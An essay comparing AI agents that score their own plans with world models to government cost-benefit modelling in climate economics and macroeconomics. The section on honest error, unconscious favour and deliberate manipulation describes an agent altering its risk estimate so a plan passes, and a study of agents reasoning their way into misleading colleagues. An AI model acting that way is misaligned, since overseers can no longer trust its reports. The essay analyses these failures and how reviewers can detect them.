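# Can an AI agent be trusted to judge its own plans by simulating their consequences?

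## How an agent evaluates a plan by simulating its consequences

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages and changing files. Before taking a planned action, some agents predict its outcome, score that outcome, and go ahead only if the score is good enough. Whatever an agent uses to make the prediction is its world model. This may be a simulator trained on records of past events, a language model instructed to forecast, or a set of equations.

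Governments have long judged their own policies in much the same way, using economic models to predict their effects. In both settings, the same party often proposes the action, chooses the model, sets the assumptions and interprets the result. Such an evaluation can be careful and correct, but at several steps a small choice decides the answer. Those steps are easiest to find by going through the procedure slowly.

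### The procedure

Suppose a company's server has almost run out of disk space, and an agent must keep the nightly backup running. The agent proposes deleting all access logs older than 90 days. This would free space immediately, but any trouble would come much later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaning logs as an example of an action that looks reasonable now but leaves a future audit with nothing to trace. The figures that follow are invented.

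The agent first describes the present situation, including how full the disk is, what the logs contain, and whether other copies exist, and then states the action. Its world model predicts that the backup will run, that nothing else will happen for two years, and that there will then be a 10 percent chance of an auditor asking for the missing logs. The agent assigns a value to each outcome, setting the cost of failing the audit at £20,000. It weights each value by the outcome's probability, discounts later outcomes, and adds up the results. It then compares the total with a baseline, which is what it assumes will happen if it leaves the logs alone. Finally, it either acts or changes the plan.

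The baseline is easy to get wrong. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official manual for weighing public spending proposals, calls the baseline "business as usual" and warns that this "does not mean doing nothing". People keep pursuing their aims with the means they already have. In the server case, staff would notice the disk warning and rent more storage for £500.

In symbols, the value of an action is

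V(a) = Σ E[v(sₜ) | s₀, a, M] / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, …, H

E is the expected value, which is the average over all outcomes possible under the model, each weighted by its probability. The vertical bar means "given". So the formula sums discounted expected value over time, under the model and given the action. An economist judging a tax fills in the same terms as an agent judging a command.

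| Term | Meaning | A rise in fuel duty | Deleting the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | the situation now | fuel sales, traffic, incomes | a nearly full disk, old logs |
| a | the proposed action | 5p more on a litre | the delete command |
| M | the world model | equations for how drivers and firms respond to prices | a language model's forecast |
| sₜ | the predicted situation t years on | less driving, cleaner air, dearer deliveries | backup runs; later, perhaps, an audit |
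| v | the value of a situation | benefits to society less costs, in pounds | gains less losses to the company, in pounds |
| r | the discount rate, a yearly markdown on later amounts | 3.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| H | the horizon, how far ahead to look | 10 years | 2 years |

The agent carries out plan a if V(a) − V(b) is above zero, where b is the baseline, and no other candidate has a higher value.

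In the tax column, the revenue cancels out of the total because the UK government treats it as a transfer, a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient. That leaves the effects of changes in behaviour, such as the journeys people give up and the pollution they no longer cause. Before considering who pays, the verdict on the tax therefore depends almost entirely on how well M predicts people's reactions. The agent's verdict on its own plan similarly depends on its forecast of what the auditor will do.

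Deleting the logs costs nothing now but carries an expected loss of £2,000 in year 2 (10 percent of £20,000), or £1,867 at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. The baseline of leaving things alone costs £500, so deletion is £1,367 worse and the agent should revise its plan. It might instead compress the old logs and move them to archive storage for £60, which keeps the logs and costs £440 less than the baseline.

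### Where a choice can turn the verdict

Nothing in that calculation was dishonest, and nothing in it was secure either. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Deletion | Baseline | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −£1,867 | −£500 | −£1,367 | keep the logs |
| Horizon of 1 year instead of 2 | £0 | −£500 | +£500 | delete |
| Chance of an audit 2 percent instead of 10 | −£373 | −£500 | +£127 | delete |
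| Cost of a failed audit £5,000 instead of £20,000 | −£467 | −£500 | +£33 | delete |
| Without deletion the server crashes, at a cost of £3,000 | −£1,867 | −£3,000 | +£1,133 | delete |

An agent could defend any of these. Few companies know whether the chance of an audit is 10 percent or 2 percent, and the answer changes at about 2.7 percent. Economists call this threshold a switching value, and the UK government tells its officials to calculate it. The discount rate hardly matters over two years, since it would have to exceed 100 percent to make the deletion worthwhile, but over a century it can matter more than everything else.

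The evaluation also depends on how the situation is described and which plans are compared, and neither choice appears as a number. If the agent writes "old temporary files" instead of "the only copy of the access records", the world model will forecast from that description and won't predict a problem with an audit. The £60 archive is the best plan available, but the agent can choose it only if it is on the list. An agent that compares deletion only with a crashed server will always choose deletion.

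### Where the method came from

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of evaluating plans by simulating their consequences to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943, Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. It used one model with two sets of instructions, one for proposing the next step and the other for predicting the situation after that step. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the model would suggest picking up the orange block and then describe where all the blocks now stood. A search procedure tried many simulated sequences and kept a running estimate of each step's expected future reward, which corresponds to V(a) above.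 The designers could choose how to define the reward, and one version was the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether its own reasoning step was correct. On block problems of two, four and six steps, the method solved 64 percent on average, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved almost none.

In that puzzle, nothing real happened until the plan was complete, but actions on the web have real effects, and many of them are permanent. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from agents that kept buying the same non-refundable flight ticket. They showed the leading models of the time a web page, an action and two possible next pages, and asked which page would follow. The models were right 55 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the true next page for each of ten possible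 actions, it chose the right action 73 percent of the time, up from 53 percent. Knowing the outcomes helped, but the models predicted them poorly, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict them.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a simple version of this procedure in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* At every page, the agent lists a few candidate actions. A language model briefly describes what each action would change, and a language model then scores the imagined result. The score is 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track, and 0 if it would have gone wrong. The agent averages the scores over several simulations, carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again. On 100 tasks on real websites, this agent succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for an agent that reacted to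 each page without simulating. In a separate test, scoring the candidates without simulating them brought only a small gain, so the simulations themselves contributed to the improvement.

Their results also give a reason to be careful about H. The agent did best when it looked one step ahead. At two and three steps it still beat the reactive agent, but by less. The model had begun to predict convenient follow-up actions, such as clicks on buttons that were missing from its own predicted page, which made every path look more or less right.

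The scoring scale v also deserves scrutiny, because it measures only progress on the task. Deleting the logs gets the highest score, since the disk has space, the backup runs and the task is complete. A predicted consequence affects the score only if v counts it, so the audit would get no weight even if the world model predicted it perfectly.

Since 2026, several groups, including Chen and colleagues, have used the same kind of forecast as a safety check. These predictive guardrails warn about a risky action or block it before the agent carries it out.

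### How far the evaluator stands from the proposer

The formula is the same no matter who fills it in. In practice, the separation between the party that proposes a plan and the party that evaluates it varies widely, with four main degrees.

When planning and evaluation are least separated, the agent does both in the same conversation. It writes a plan, then immediately forecasts its consequences and scores it, with all its earlier arguments for the plan still in context.

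A fresh conversation with the same model removes those arguments, but the two copies still share their training, so if the proposer never learned something about audits, neither did the evaluator. The 2023 system belongs near this end, because it used a single model for every role, with separate instructions for each. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the same model proposes the steps and supplies the reward for each one.

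A model that checks another model's plans may have different blind spots from the one that made them. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used the same model for acting and predicting by default, but added runs in which one company's model acted and another's predicted. A second model can also do only part of the evaluation, so it matters which part. In some runs, Gu and colleagues used a small model of their own to imagine the next page, while GPT-4o still scored the results.

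The most independent evaluator is a different organisation that gains nothing if the action goes ahead. This is hard to arrange. Zhang and colleagues describe a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. It has to test rare and dangerous situations, which in practice means simulation, and the most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it contains details of the sensors and known faults that nobody else has. The agency may then be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only under conditions the vendor picked. They conclude that someone independent has to define the test conditions as well as run the test.

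The same reasoning applies when the evaluator runs on another company's server. If the agent sends its plan there with the note "old temporary files", the outside model bases its evaluation on the agent's own description. An outside evaluator also gives little protection if the agent can skip it. Zhao and colleagues compare a set-up in which the agent may choose whether to consult the forecast with one in which actions must pass a check before they run.

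### Honest error, unconscious favour, deliberate manipulation

Suppose the agent estimates a 2 percent chance of an audit, deletes the logs, and is then audited. The audit alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. But suppose the true chance was 10 percent. The agent could have reached the 2 percent estimate in three different ways.

The agent may have made an honest error. The world model had no information about the company's contracts, one of which requires the company to keep its logs, and it would have given the same 2 percent no matter whose plan it was. Even extensive testing can miss this kind of error if the test has the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, then scores well when tested in the same simulator.

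Or the agent may have favoured its plan without ever treating the estimate as false. The evidence allowed anything from 1 to 15 percent, and the agent, which had a backup to get running, chose a figure near the bottom of that range. It would have chosen a higher one for a rival's proposal. This is unconscious favour, in the sense that no step in the reasoning recognises the figure as wrong. The term makes no claim about whether an AI system has experiences. People often show the same bias. The UK government regards over-optimism about key assumptions as a proven tendency, and has its officials raise their estimates of costs and lower their estimates of benefits to allow for it.

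In deliberate manipulation, by contrast, the agent might run the simulation with an estimate of 10 percent, see the plan fail, and change the estimate to 2 percent even though it still considers 10 percent more accurate.

The line between favour and manipulation is blurred, and AI agents have already faced cases near it. *Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that must choose between honesty, keeping a confidence and finishing a task. In one scenario, an agent knows that two colleagues, Alice and Carol, each privately refuse to work with a third, Bob. It considers saying that one of them is well suited to a different task. The agent first calls this a contradiction, but ends up calling the framing truthful or defensible. The study labels this motivated reasoning and distinguishes it from cases where the agent continues to acknowledge the falsehood. In about half of the classified runs where agents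 misdirected others, the agent ended up either reasoning this way or replacing the original question with another. An agent that lowers its estimate from 10 percent to 2 this way abandons a better judgment within a few lines of reasoning.

All of these agents would file the same report, which gives an audit risk of 2 percent and approves the deletion. Someone who sees only the final figures cannot tell the agents apart, but the right fix depends on which agent wrote the report. More data about contracts would correct an honest error, but it would not stop an agent that already had the right number from replacing it. A reviewer needs to see the runs that agent discarded to identify it.

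## Putting a value on outcomes: the record of climate economics

The discount rate barely mattered for the server logs, but climate economists have disagreed about it for decades because most of the harm from today's emissions lies far in the future. Much of the argument concerns the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A regulation passes a cost-benefit test if it cuts emissions for less than this amount per tonne.

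Economists estimate the figure with an integrated assessment model, which joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The most widely used is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the DICE-2023 version.

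### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a sum of money

DICE-2023 first calculates emissions for each future period from projections of population, productivity and the carbon dioxide released per unit of output. The oceans and land absorb some of this carbon dioxide, but they absorb less of it as emissions accumulate, so a larger share stays in the air.

The amount in the air determines the warming. In DICE-2023, doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3°C.

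A damage function then turns warming into lost output:

Ω = 0.00347 × T²

T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, and Ω is the share of world output lost, which is 3.1 percent at 3°C and 7.0 percent at 4.5°C. Barrage and Nordhaus took about half of the 3.1 percent from published studies of climate damage. They added 1 percentage point for tipping points, based on a separate study, and 0.5 points for harms the studies leave out, based on their own judgement.

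Because the formula squares T, an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world. A further tenth of a degree reduces output by 0.07 percent at 1°C of warming and by 0.21 percent at 3°C. The social cost of carbon therefore depends on the baseline. For 2020, it is $66 if current policies continue and $50 if every country follows the policy that scores best in the model.

Finally, the economist compares a future that includes the extra tonne with one that doesn't, discounts the difference in consumption in each period, and adds up the results. The total is V(a) − V(b) again, with emitting the extra tonne as the action.

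### What goes into the discount rate

Suppose an action brings a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 100 in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the harm counts as 100 / 1.02¹⁰⁰ = 13.8 today, which is more than the benefit, so the action is not worthwhile. At 3 percent, the harm counts as only 5.2, so the action is worthwhile. The conclusion changes at about 2.3 percent, even though the predicted outcomes are the same at every rate.

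Economists usually build the rate from three parts, using a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

The first part, δ, is pure time preference, a yearly discount on people's welfare just because they live later. The second, η, is aversion to inequality, which measures how much less an extra pound is worth to someone richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra pound is worth half as much to the richer person when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. The third part, g, is the growth rate of consumption per person.

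The formula multiplies η by g because growth makes later people richer. After t years of growth, consumption per person is eᵍᵗ times what it was, so an extra pound is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much to people then as it is to people now. Pure time preference reduces that value by a further factor of e^(−δt). Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the same as discounting at a rate of δ + ηg.

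Only g is a forecast, which someone alive in a century could check. The other two, δ and η, are ethical choices about how much to count the welfare of people who live later or have more. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, notes that financial data suggest a δ of 2 to 5 percent, but he doubts that figures drawn from investors and consumers should determine what one generation owes another. He treats δ as a choice for policymakers and accepts that it could be positive, zero or negative. He considers about 1 to 3 a reasonable range for η when it represents a view about inequality between generations.

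The growth forecast can also change whether an action passes. Suppose δ is 0.5 percent and η is 1. Pindyck puts historical growth in American consumption per person at 1.5 to 2 percent a year. At the low end of that range, the discount rate is 2 percent and the action above fails. At the high end, the rate is 2.5 percent, the future cost is worth 8.5 today, and the action passes. Someone who wanted it to pass could therefore assume slightly higher growth without changing the ethical parameters.

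### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers is between Nordhaus and the British economist Nicholas Stern. According to Pindyck, Stern's 2007 review set δ at about zero, on the ethical ground that people should not count for less because they are born later, and η at 1. Nordhaus, in a book published in 2008, chose values to match market data, with δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. If growth is 2 percent, Stern's discount rate is about 2 percent and Nordhaus's is 5.5 percent.

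Stern concluded that the world needed immediate and drastic cuts in emissions, which implied a social cost of carbon above $200. Nordhaus found that the cuts should start small, with a social cost of carbon of around $20 or less. Pindyck attributes most of this gap to the discount rate, though the two also differed on damages, the cost of cutting emissions and how strongly the climate responds. He says Stern would have found a low social cost of carbon with Nordhaus's inputs, and vice versa. He also thinks that Stern's assumptions generally fell outside the consensus range.

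At a discount rate of 2 percent, the action in the example, which gains 10 now, is not worth taking if the loss in a hundred years exceeds 72. At 5.5 percent, the loss would have to exceed about 2,100.

A serious argument for using market rates is that money spent on cutting emissions could be invested elsewhere, and 10 invested at 5 percent grows to about 1,300 in a century. If cutting emissions would spare future people a loss of only 100, they would be better off with the investment. But this holds only if somebody makes the investment and keeps it intact for a hundred years, and an ordinary cost-benefit test doesn't check whether anyone will. Market rates also reflect people's decisions about their own money, while most of those who will bear the climate losses have no say in those decisions.

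In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Barrage and Nordhaus say they set the ethical parameters to match market interest rates and returns. They compare this to a marine biologist describing what whales eat without judging whether it is fair to the minnows. That works for describing how economies behave, but a government that uses the result to decide how much to cut emissions is also using the market rate as an ethical judgement.

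In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate. The table lists this cost in 2019 dollars at five constant rates, next to the present value of a cost of 100 due in a hundred years.

| Discount rate | Value today of 100 due in 100 years | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Social cost of carbon, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.8 | $32 | $74 |
| 4 percent | 2.0 | $49 | $107 |
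| 3 percent | 5.2 | $87 | $172 |
| 2 percent | 13.8 | $176 | $302 |
| 1 percent | 37.0 | $485 | $695 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the 2020 figure fifteenfold. The increase is smaller than in the second column because some of the damage occurs within a hundred years.

The discount rate also affects which temperature target looks worthwhile. With the model's standard settings, the best policy lets warming reach 2.6°C in 2100. The discount rate in those settings starts at 4.5 percent, the sum of a 2 percent risk-free return and half of a 5 percent risk premium, and declines over time. At a constant 2 percent, limiting warming to 2°C passes the cost-benefit test.

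### The official American figure

The US government's estimate has changed as successive administrations have reset these assumptions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using a social cost of carbon after a court ruling on fuel efficiency in 2008. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, and on Pindyck for the early figures.

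| Administration | Estimate per tonne | Discount rate | Damages counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $21, raised to $33 in 2013 | 3 percent | worldwide |
| Trump, 2019 | $1 to $8 | 7 to 3 percent | United States only |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 3 percent | worldwide |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 to $380, for emissions in 2030 | 2.5 to 1.5 percent | worldwide |
| Trump, 2025 | no official figure | 3 and 7 percent, if the law requires an estimate | United States only, unless the law requires more |

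The rows use different price levels and emission years, so they don't reliably show how large each change was. Some closer comparisons are possible.

The Obama administration's working group ran three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND. It used a discount rate of 3 percent for its main figure but never claimed that this was the correct rate. According to *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), the group chose 3 percent because it was a middling number that all its members could accept.

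The first Trump administration kept similar models but counted only damage inside the United States, and added estimates at a 7 percent discount rate. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the old and new estimates for 2020 emissions at the same 3 percent rate and in the same year's dollars, and found a drop from $50 to $7. Counting only domestic damage therefore cut the estimate about sevenfold, even without the higher discount rate.

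The government had a precedent for both changes. Its 2003 manual for judging regulations already told agencies to use rates of 3 and 7 percent and to focus on domestic effects, so the worldwide figure had departed from the manual. The objections are also substantial. Kingdon and Rennert, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, argue that a 7 percent rate doesn't fit the kind of output these models produce, and that a domestic figure ignores both damage that spills across borders and the chance that other countries will cut their emissions in return. Supporters of a domestic figure doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate, and hold that federal agencies should put American interests first. A model can estimate the spillovers, but how much weight an American agency should give to harm in other countries is a question of values.

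The Biden administration restored the worldwide figure, and in 2023 EPA adopted newer research and lower discount rates. At a 2.5 percent rate, the newer research and methods raised the estimate for emissions in 2030 from $89 to $140, in 2020 dollars. Lowering the rate to 1.5 percent had a much larger effect, raising the estimate from $140 to $380.

In 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew the federal estimates of the social cost of carbon. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only as far as the law plainly requires, and not to put a monetary value on the harm even when they quantify the emissions. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the revoked Biden-era figure was $190 a ton.

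Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, justified the instruction by citing uncertainty about climate science, economic growth, population, technology and the right discount rate. He argued that setting such uncertain figures against firmer costs would mislead the public. A precise-looking number can mislead, but so can leaving the damage out, which gives the same total as assuming it is zero. An agency unsure whether a tonne of emissions costs $50 or $500 has no grounds for that assumption.

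EPA has since made large decisions under this guidance. In September 2026 it repealed most of the 2024 limits on carbon emissions from power plants. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) reports EPA's estimate that the repeal will save $160 billion in present value. Outsiders do not always accept such estimates. EPA found that repealing vehicle standards would save money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) finds that it would cost more than $700 billion.

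### Pindyck's case against the models

Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also thinks the uncertainties are too great for integrated assessment models. He calls the models "close to useless" for choosing a policy, because they give an impression of knowledge that nobody has. But he draws a different conclusion from Clark's. He compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, and sees a case for a carbon tax now, at a rough starting rate that governments can adjust later.

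He begins with the inputs. Economists disagree about δ and η, so a modeller can defend a wide range of discount rates, and the models "can be used to obtain almost any result one desires". A modeller who already favours strict or lax policy can pick a rate that supports it, and the opinion then looks like a scientific result. He even says there is hardly any need for a model, because choosing the discount rate more or less determines the answer.

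Barrage and Nordhaus compared DICE-2023 with several other models and found that the estimates were close once the discount rate was the same. This suggests that much of the difference between the models' estimates comes from the choice of rate. It can also count in the models' favour, because economists who agreed on a rate would probably agree on much of the rest. But the models draw on overlapping research about climate damage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

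Pindyck also doubts the climate side of the models. Warming sets off feedbacks that cause more warming. A simple formula for the total warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is λ = λ₀ / (1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks. Feedbacks multiply the warming by 2.5 if f is 0.6, by 3.3 if it is 0.7, and by 5 if it is 0.8, so a small error in f can become a large error in λ. When Pindyck wrote, averaging the published studies gave about a 5 percent chance that a doubling would bring more than 7°C of warming, and he thought even that estimate implied more knowledge than scientists had.

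He criticizes the damage function most harshly. Economic theory doesn't determine its shape, so in his view modellers made one up. They typically chose numbers that gave a loss of 1 or 2 percent of output for 2°C of warming and 2 to 4 percent for 3 or 4°C, because those figures matched common opinion. Nordhaus had supported his numbers by citing a range published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had taken it from a survey of such models.

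The shape of the damage formula matters most at high temperatures, where there is the least evidence. The DICE formula gives a loss of 3.1 percent at 3°C and 12.5 percent at 6°C. If it used the cube of T instead of the square, and still gave the same loss at 3°C, the loss at 6°C would be 25 percent. No one has observed a modern economy at 6°C of warming, so no one knows which figure is closer to the truth.

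The models also usually assume that warming lowers the level of output, while Pindyck cites evidence from 136 countries that it lowers the growth rate. If warming cut yearly growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, the loss in any one year would be small, but after a century output would be 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

His last objection is that the models provide no useful information about catastrophic outcomes, such as a collapse in output. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely kinds of climate change do too little damage in present value to justify drastic action, so in his view the case for it depends on these unlikely catastrophes.

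### How well the replies answer him

In the 2015 paper, Pindyck expects some defenders of the models to reply that governments need some model, since even an expert's hunch rests on a model in the expert's head, and that an explicit one is better. He largely accepts this, because his own alternative is a small model. Experts would list a few possible catastrophes and agree on rough probabilities. His illustration uses a 20 percent chance of losing 10 percent of output in fifty years' time, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent, and a 5 percent chance of losing half. The government would discount the expected loss to today and divide it by the tonnes of emissions people would have to cut to prevent it.

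The expected loss in that example is 7.5 percent of output. Discounting it over fifty years reduces it to 1.7 percent of output at a discount rate of 3 percent, or 4.6 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Pindyck admits that his method still depends on the discount rate, so it is no better than DICE in this respect. Its advantage is that a reader can see every assumption within a few minutes and is likely to recognize that the probabilities are guesses.

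Another reply is to use ranges of values instead of single numbers. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, ran a new model with probability distributions for economic growth, the climate and damages. Their average was $185 per tonne, and the middle 90 percent of results fell between $44 and $413.

Using a distribution instead of its average can correct a mistake. Suppose the discount rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A cost of 100 a century from now is worth 37.0 today at the first rate and 0.8 at the second. The average of those values is 18.9, so the action from earlier fails. At the average rate of 3 percent, the cost would be worth only 5.2 and the action would pass. The single rate that gives 18.9 is about 1.7 percent. Uncertainty about future rates therefore makes distant harm count for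 more, which is one reason the rate in DICE-2023 falls over time.

Pindyck objects that nobody knows which distributions to use. In earlier work he tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same average and spread, and they gave very different values for preventing it. He is right that distributions help much less when the equation itself may be wrong than when economists are only unsure of a number in it. Rennert and colleagues also calculated their range using a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, so it leaves out the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus over that rate. At 2 percent, DICE-2023 gives $176, close to their $185.

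Defenders can also point to better evidence on damage. The damage function in DICE-2023 is almost twice as steep as in the 2016 version, partly because of newer studies. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds deaths caused by temperature to DICE-2016 and keeps the other assumptions the same, which isolates the effect of having left those deaths out. Pindyck's claim that damage functions have no empirical foundation is now too strong for moderate warming.

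The criticism still applies at higher temperatures. He pointed out that statistical studies use short periods and small changes in the weather, from which we can learn little about life decades after a 5°C rise. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on using their formula for large temperature increases, saying that they fitted it to warming of up to 4°C. Estimates differ even at 3°C. An alternative damage function they tested puts the loss at 9 percent of output instead of 3.1 percent, which raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $50 to $124. More recent data don't guarantee a reliable estimate either, and the journal *Nature* has retracted one prominent study of climate damage.

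Old climate-economic forecasts have a mixed record. In their draft, Barrage and Nordhaus checked the 1992 version of DICE against 2015. It had projected 1.17°C of warming, and the actual figure was about 1.15°C. Its projection for carbon dioxide in the air was also very close, though its projection for emissions was too high. But Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of the output projections "a complete disaster". The 1992 version projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while the 2023 version projects $774 trillion. Part of that gap comes from a change in how economists compare currencies, and the rest from different assumptions about growth. Growth is the only forecast in the Ramsey rule, so an error in it directly changes the discount rate. No later event can show whether the rule's other inputs, δ and η, are right or wrong.

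The models have improved only a little in how they treat catastrophe. DICE-2023 adds 1 percentage point of loss at 3°C for tipping points, but its damage function still rises smoothly, with no sudden threshold. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that better damage functions cannot solve this problem, because no one can list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. They prefer what they call a guardrail approach, which they say governments already follow. A government sets a limit that avoids the most extreme harm, such as 1.5°C or 2°C of warming, and checks that it can meet the limit at an acceptable cost, rather than searching for the best trade-off.

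Setting a temperature target avoids having to price a catastrophe, but someone still has to decide what cost is acceptable, and economists disagree about the cost too. Stern and colleagues think the world can afford the 1.5°C target. Barrage and Nordhaus treat it as infeasible because, in their model, emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years to meet it.

Pindyck is right that no model can supply the discount rate, and none of the replies changes that. But a model can show which decisions depend on the rate, as DICE-2023 does for the 2°C target, which is useful to anyone who has to choose. Reporting a single figure without the discount rate used to calculate it is misleading.

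### The same choices for an agent

When an agent scores its own plans, it must also decide how far ahead to look, how to weigh different kinds of harm, and whose losses to count. The web agents built by Gu and colleagues scored only progress on the task, which gives no weight to losses that don't affect that progress. This is far more severe than using a high discount rate, since even at 7 percent a year, a loss two years away keeps 87 percent of its value.

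The choice of whose losses to count can reverse the decision about the server logs. With a 2 percent chance of an audit, deleting the logs had an expected cost of £373, compared with £500 for keeping them. Now suppose that a failed audit would also cost the company's customers £10,000, because without the logs they can't find out who looked at their records. Including the customers' losses raises the expected cost of deletion by £187 to £560, so the agent should keep the logs. An agent that counts only its owner's losses makes the same choice EPA made when it counted only damage inside the United States.

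An agent could also decide that the risk of an audit is too uncertain to value in pounds, and leave it out. Deletion would then appear to cost nothing, so the agent would rank it first.

Reporting the predicted effects in their own units, as well as in the total, can limit the damage from a bad choice of weights. *The mortality cost of carbon*, for example, estimates the deaths caused by additional emissions, which requires no price on a life and no discount rate. An agent could state that its plan would destroy the only copy of the access records, and a manager could then judge how much that matters without accepting the agent's £20,000 valuation.

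Barrage and Nordhaus publish the code for DICE, so outsiders can check the model by changing the discount rate and running it again. A language-model agent that scores plans may have no written discount rate to change, but a reviewer can estimate one by asking the agent to compare losses at different dates. If the agent treats a loss of £100 in ten years as equal to a loss of £50 today, it is discounting at about 7 percent a year. The reviewer can then ask about the same losses as part of someone else's plan. If the implied rate is higher for the agent's own plan, the agent is favouring that plan by giving less weight to its later losses.

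## Predicting how people react: the record of macroeconomics

A government that has decided how to value future losses still has to predict them, which often means predicting how people will react. How drivers respond to a rise in fuel duty, for example, depends partly on whether they expect it to last. They may buy smaller cars if they do, but will probably just pay the higher duty if they expect the next government to scrap it. Records of past behaviour reflect what people expected at the time, and a new policy can change those expectations.

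### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this undermined the way governments used economic models. Economists at the time described the economy with an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government controls, and ε is random shocks. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, for example how much of an extra pound they spend. Economists estimated θ from past records, put a new policy into x, and calculated what would follow. F and θ together correspond to the world model M in the formula for V(a).

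Lucas objected that people decide how much to spend, hire or charge by forecasting the future, and sensible forecasts take government policy into account. When the government changes its policy rule, people change their forecasts and then their behaviour. So θ depends on the rule, and an estimate made under the old rule may not hold under the new one.

He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept adjusting them, for example by lowering an equation's constant when its recent predictions had been too high. These adjustments work while θ drifts slowly, but they don't show how θ will move after a policy change. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare policies.

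Lucas used a tax credit for firms that buy equipment to show how large the error could be. Governments use such credits to raise spending temporarily, and a firm that expects the credit to end will hurry to buy. The standard estimates, however, treated the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would affect investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. The two calculations differ only in what the firms expect.

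### A Phillips curve that stops working

His best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of unemployment and wage growth in Britain over almost a century. By the 1970s the main forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

Suppose that the true relation, with invented figures, is

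u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, all in percent. Only unexpected inflation creates jobs. In Lucas's explanation, sellers see their own price before they know what is happening to prices in general. A baker who sees the price of bread go up cannot tell whether customers want more bread or everything is getting dearer. The baker guesses that it is a bit of both, and bakes somewhat more. If the baker already expected all prices to rise by that much, there is no reason to bake more.

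For years inflation has moved between 1 and 3 percent, and people have expected 2 percent. An economist who studies the records will find that u = 6 − 0.5π fits them perfectly. A government that wants 4 percent unemployment concludes that it needs 4 percent inflation. In the table, people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's.

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment forecast by the old equation | Actual unemployment |
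|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

In year 1 the policy works and the old equation is exactly right. By year 2 people expect 4 percent inflation, so the government needs 6 percent to get the same result, and 8 percent in year 3. If it had stayed at 4 percent, unemployment would have returned to 5 percent, leaving the country with twice the inflation and no extra jobs. When the government brings inflation back down in year 4, unemployment jumps to 8 percent. Average unemployment over the four years is 5 percent, the same as if the government had done nothing.

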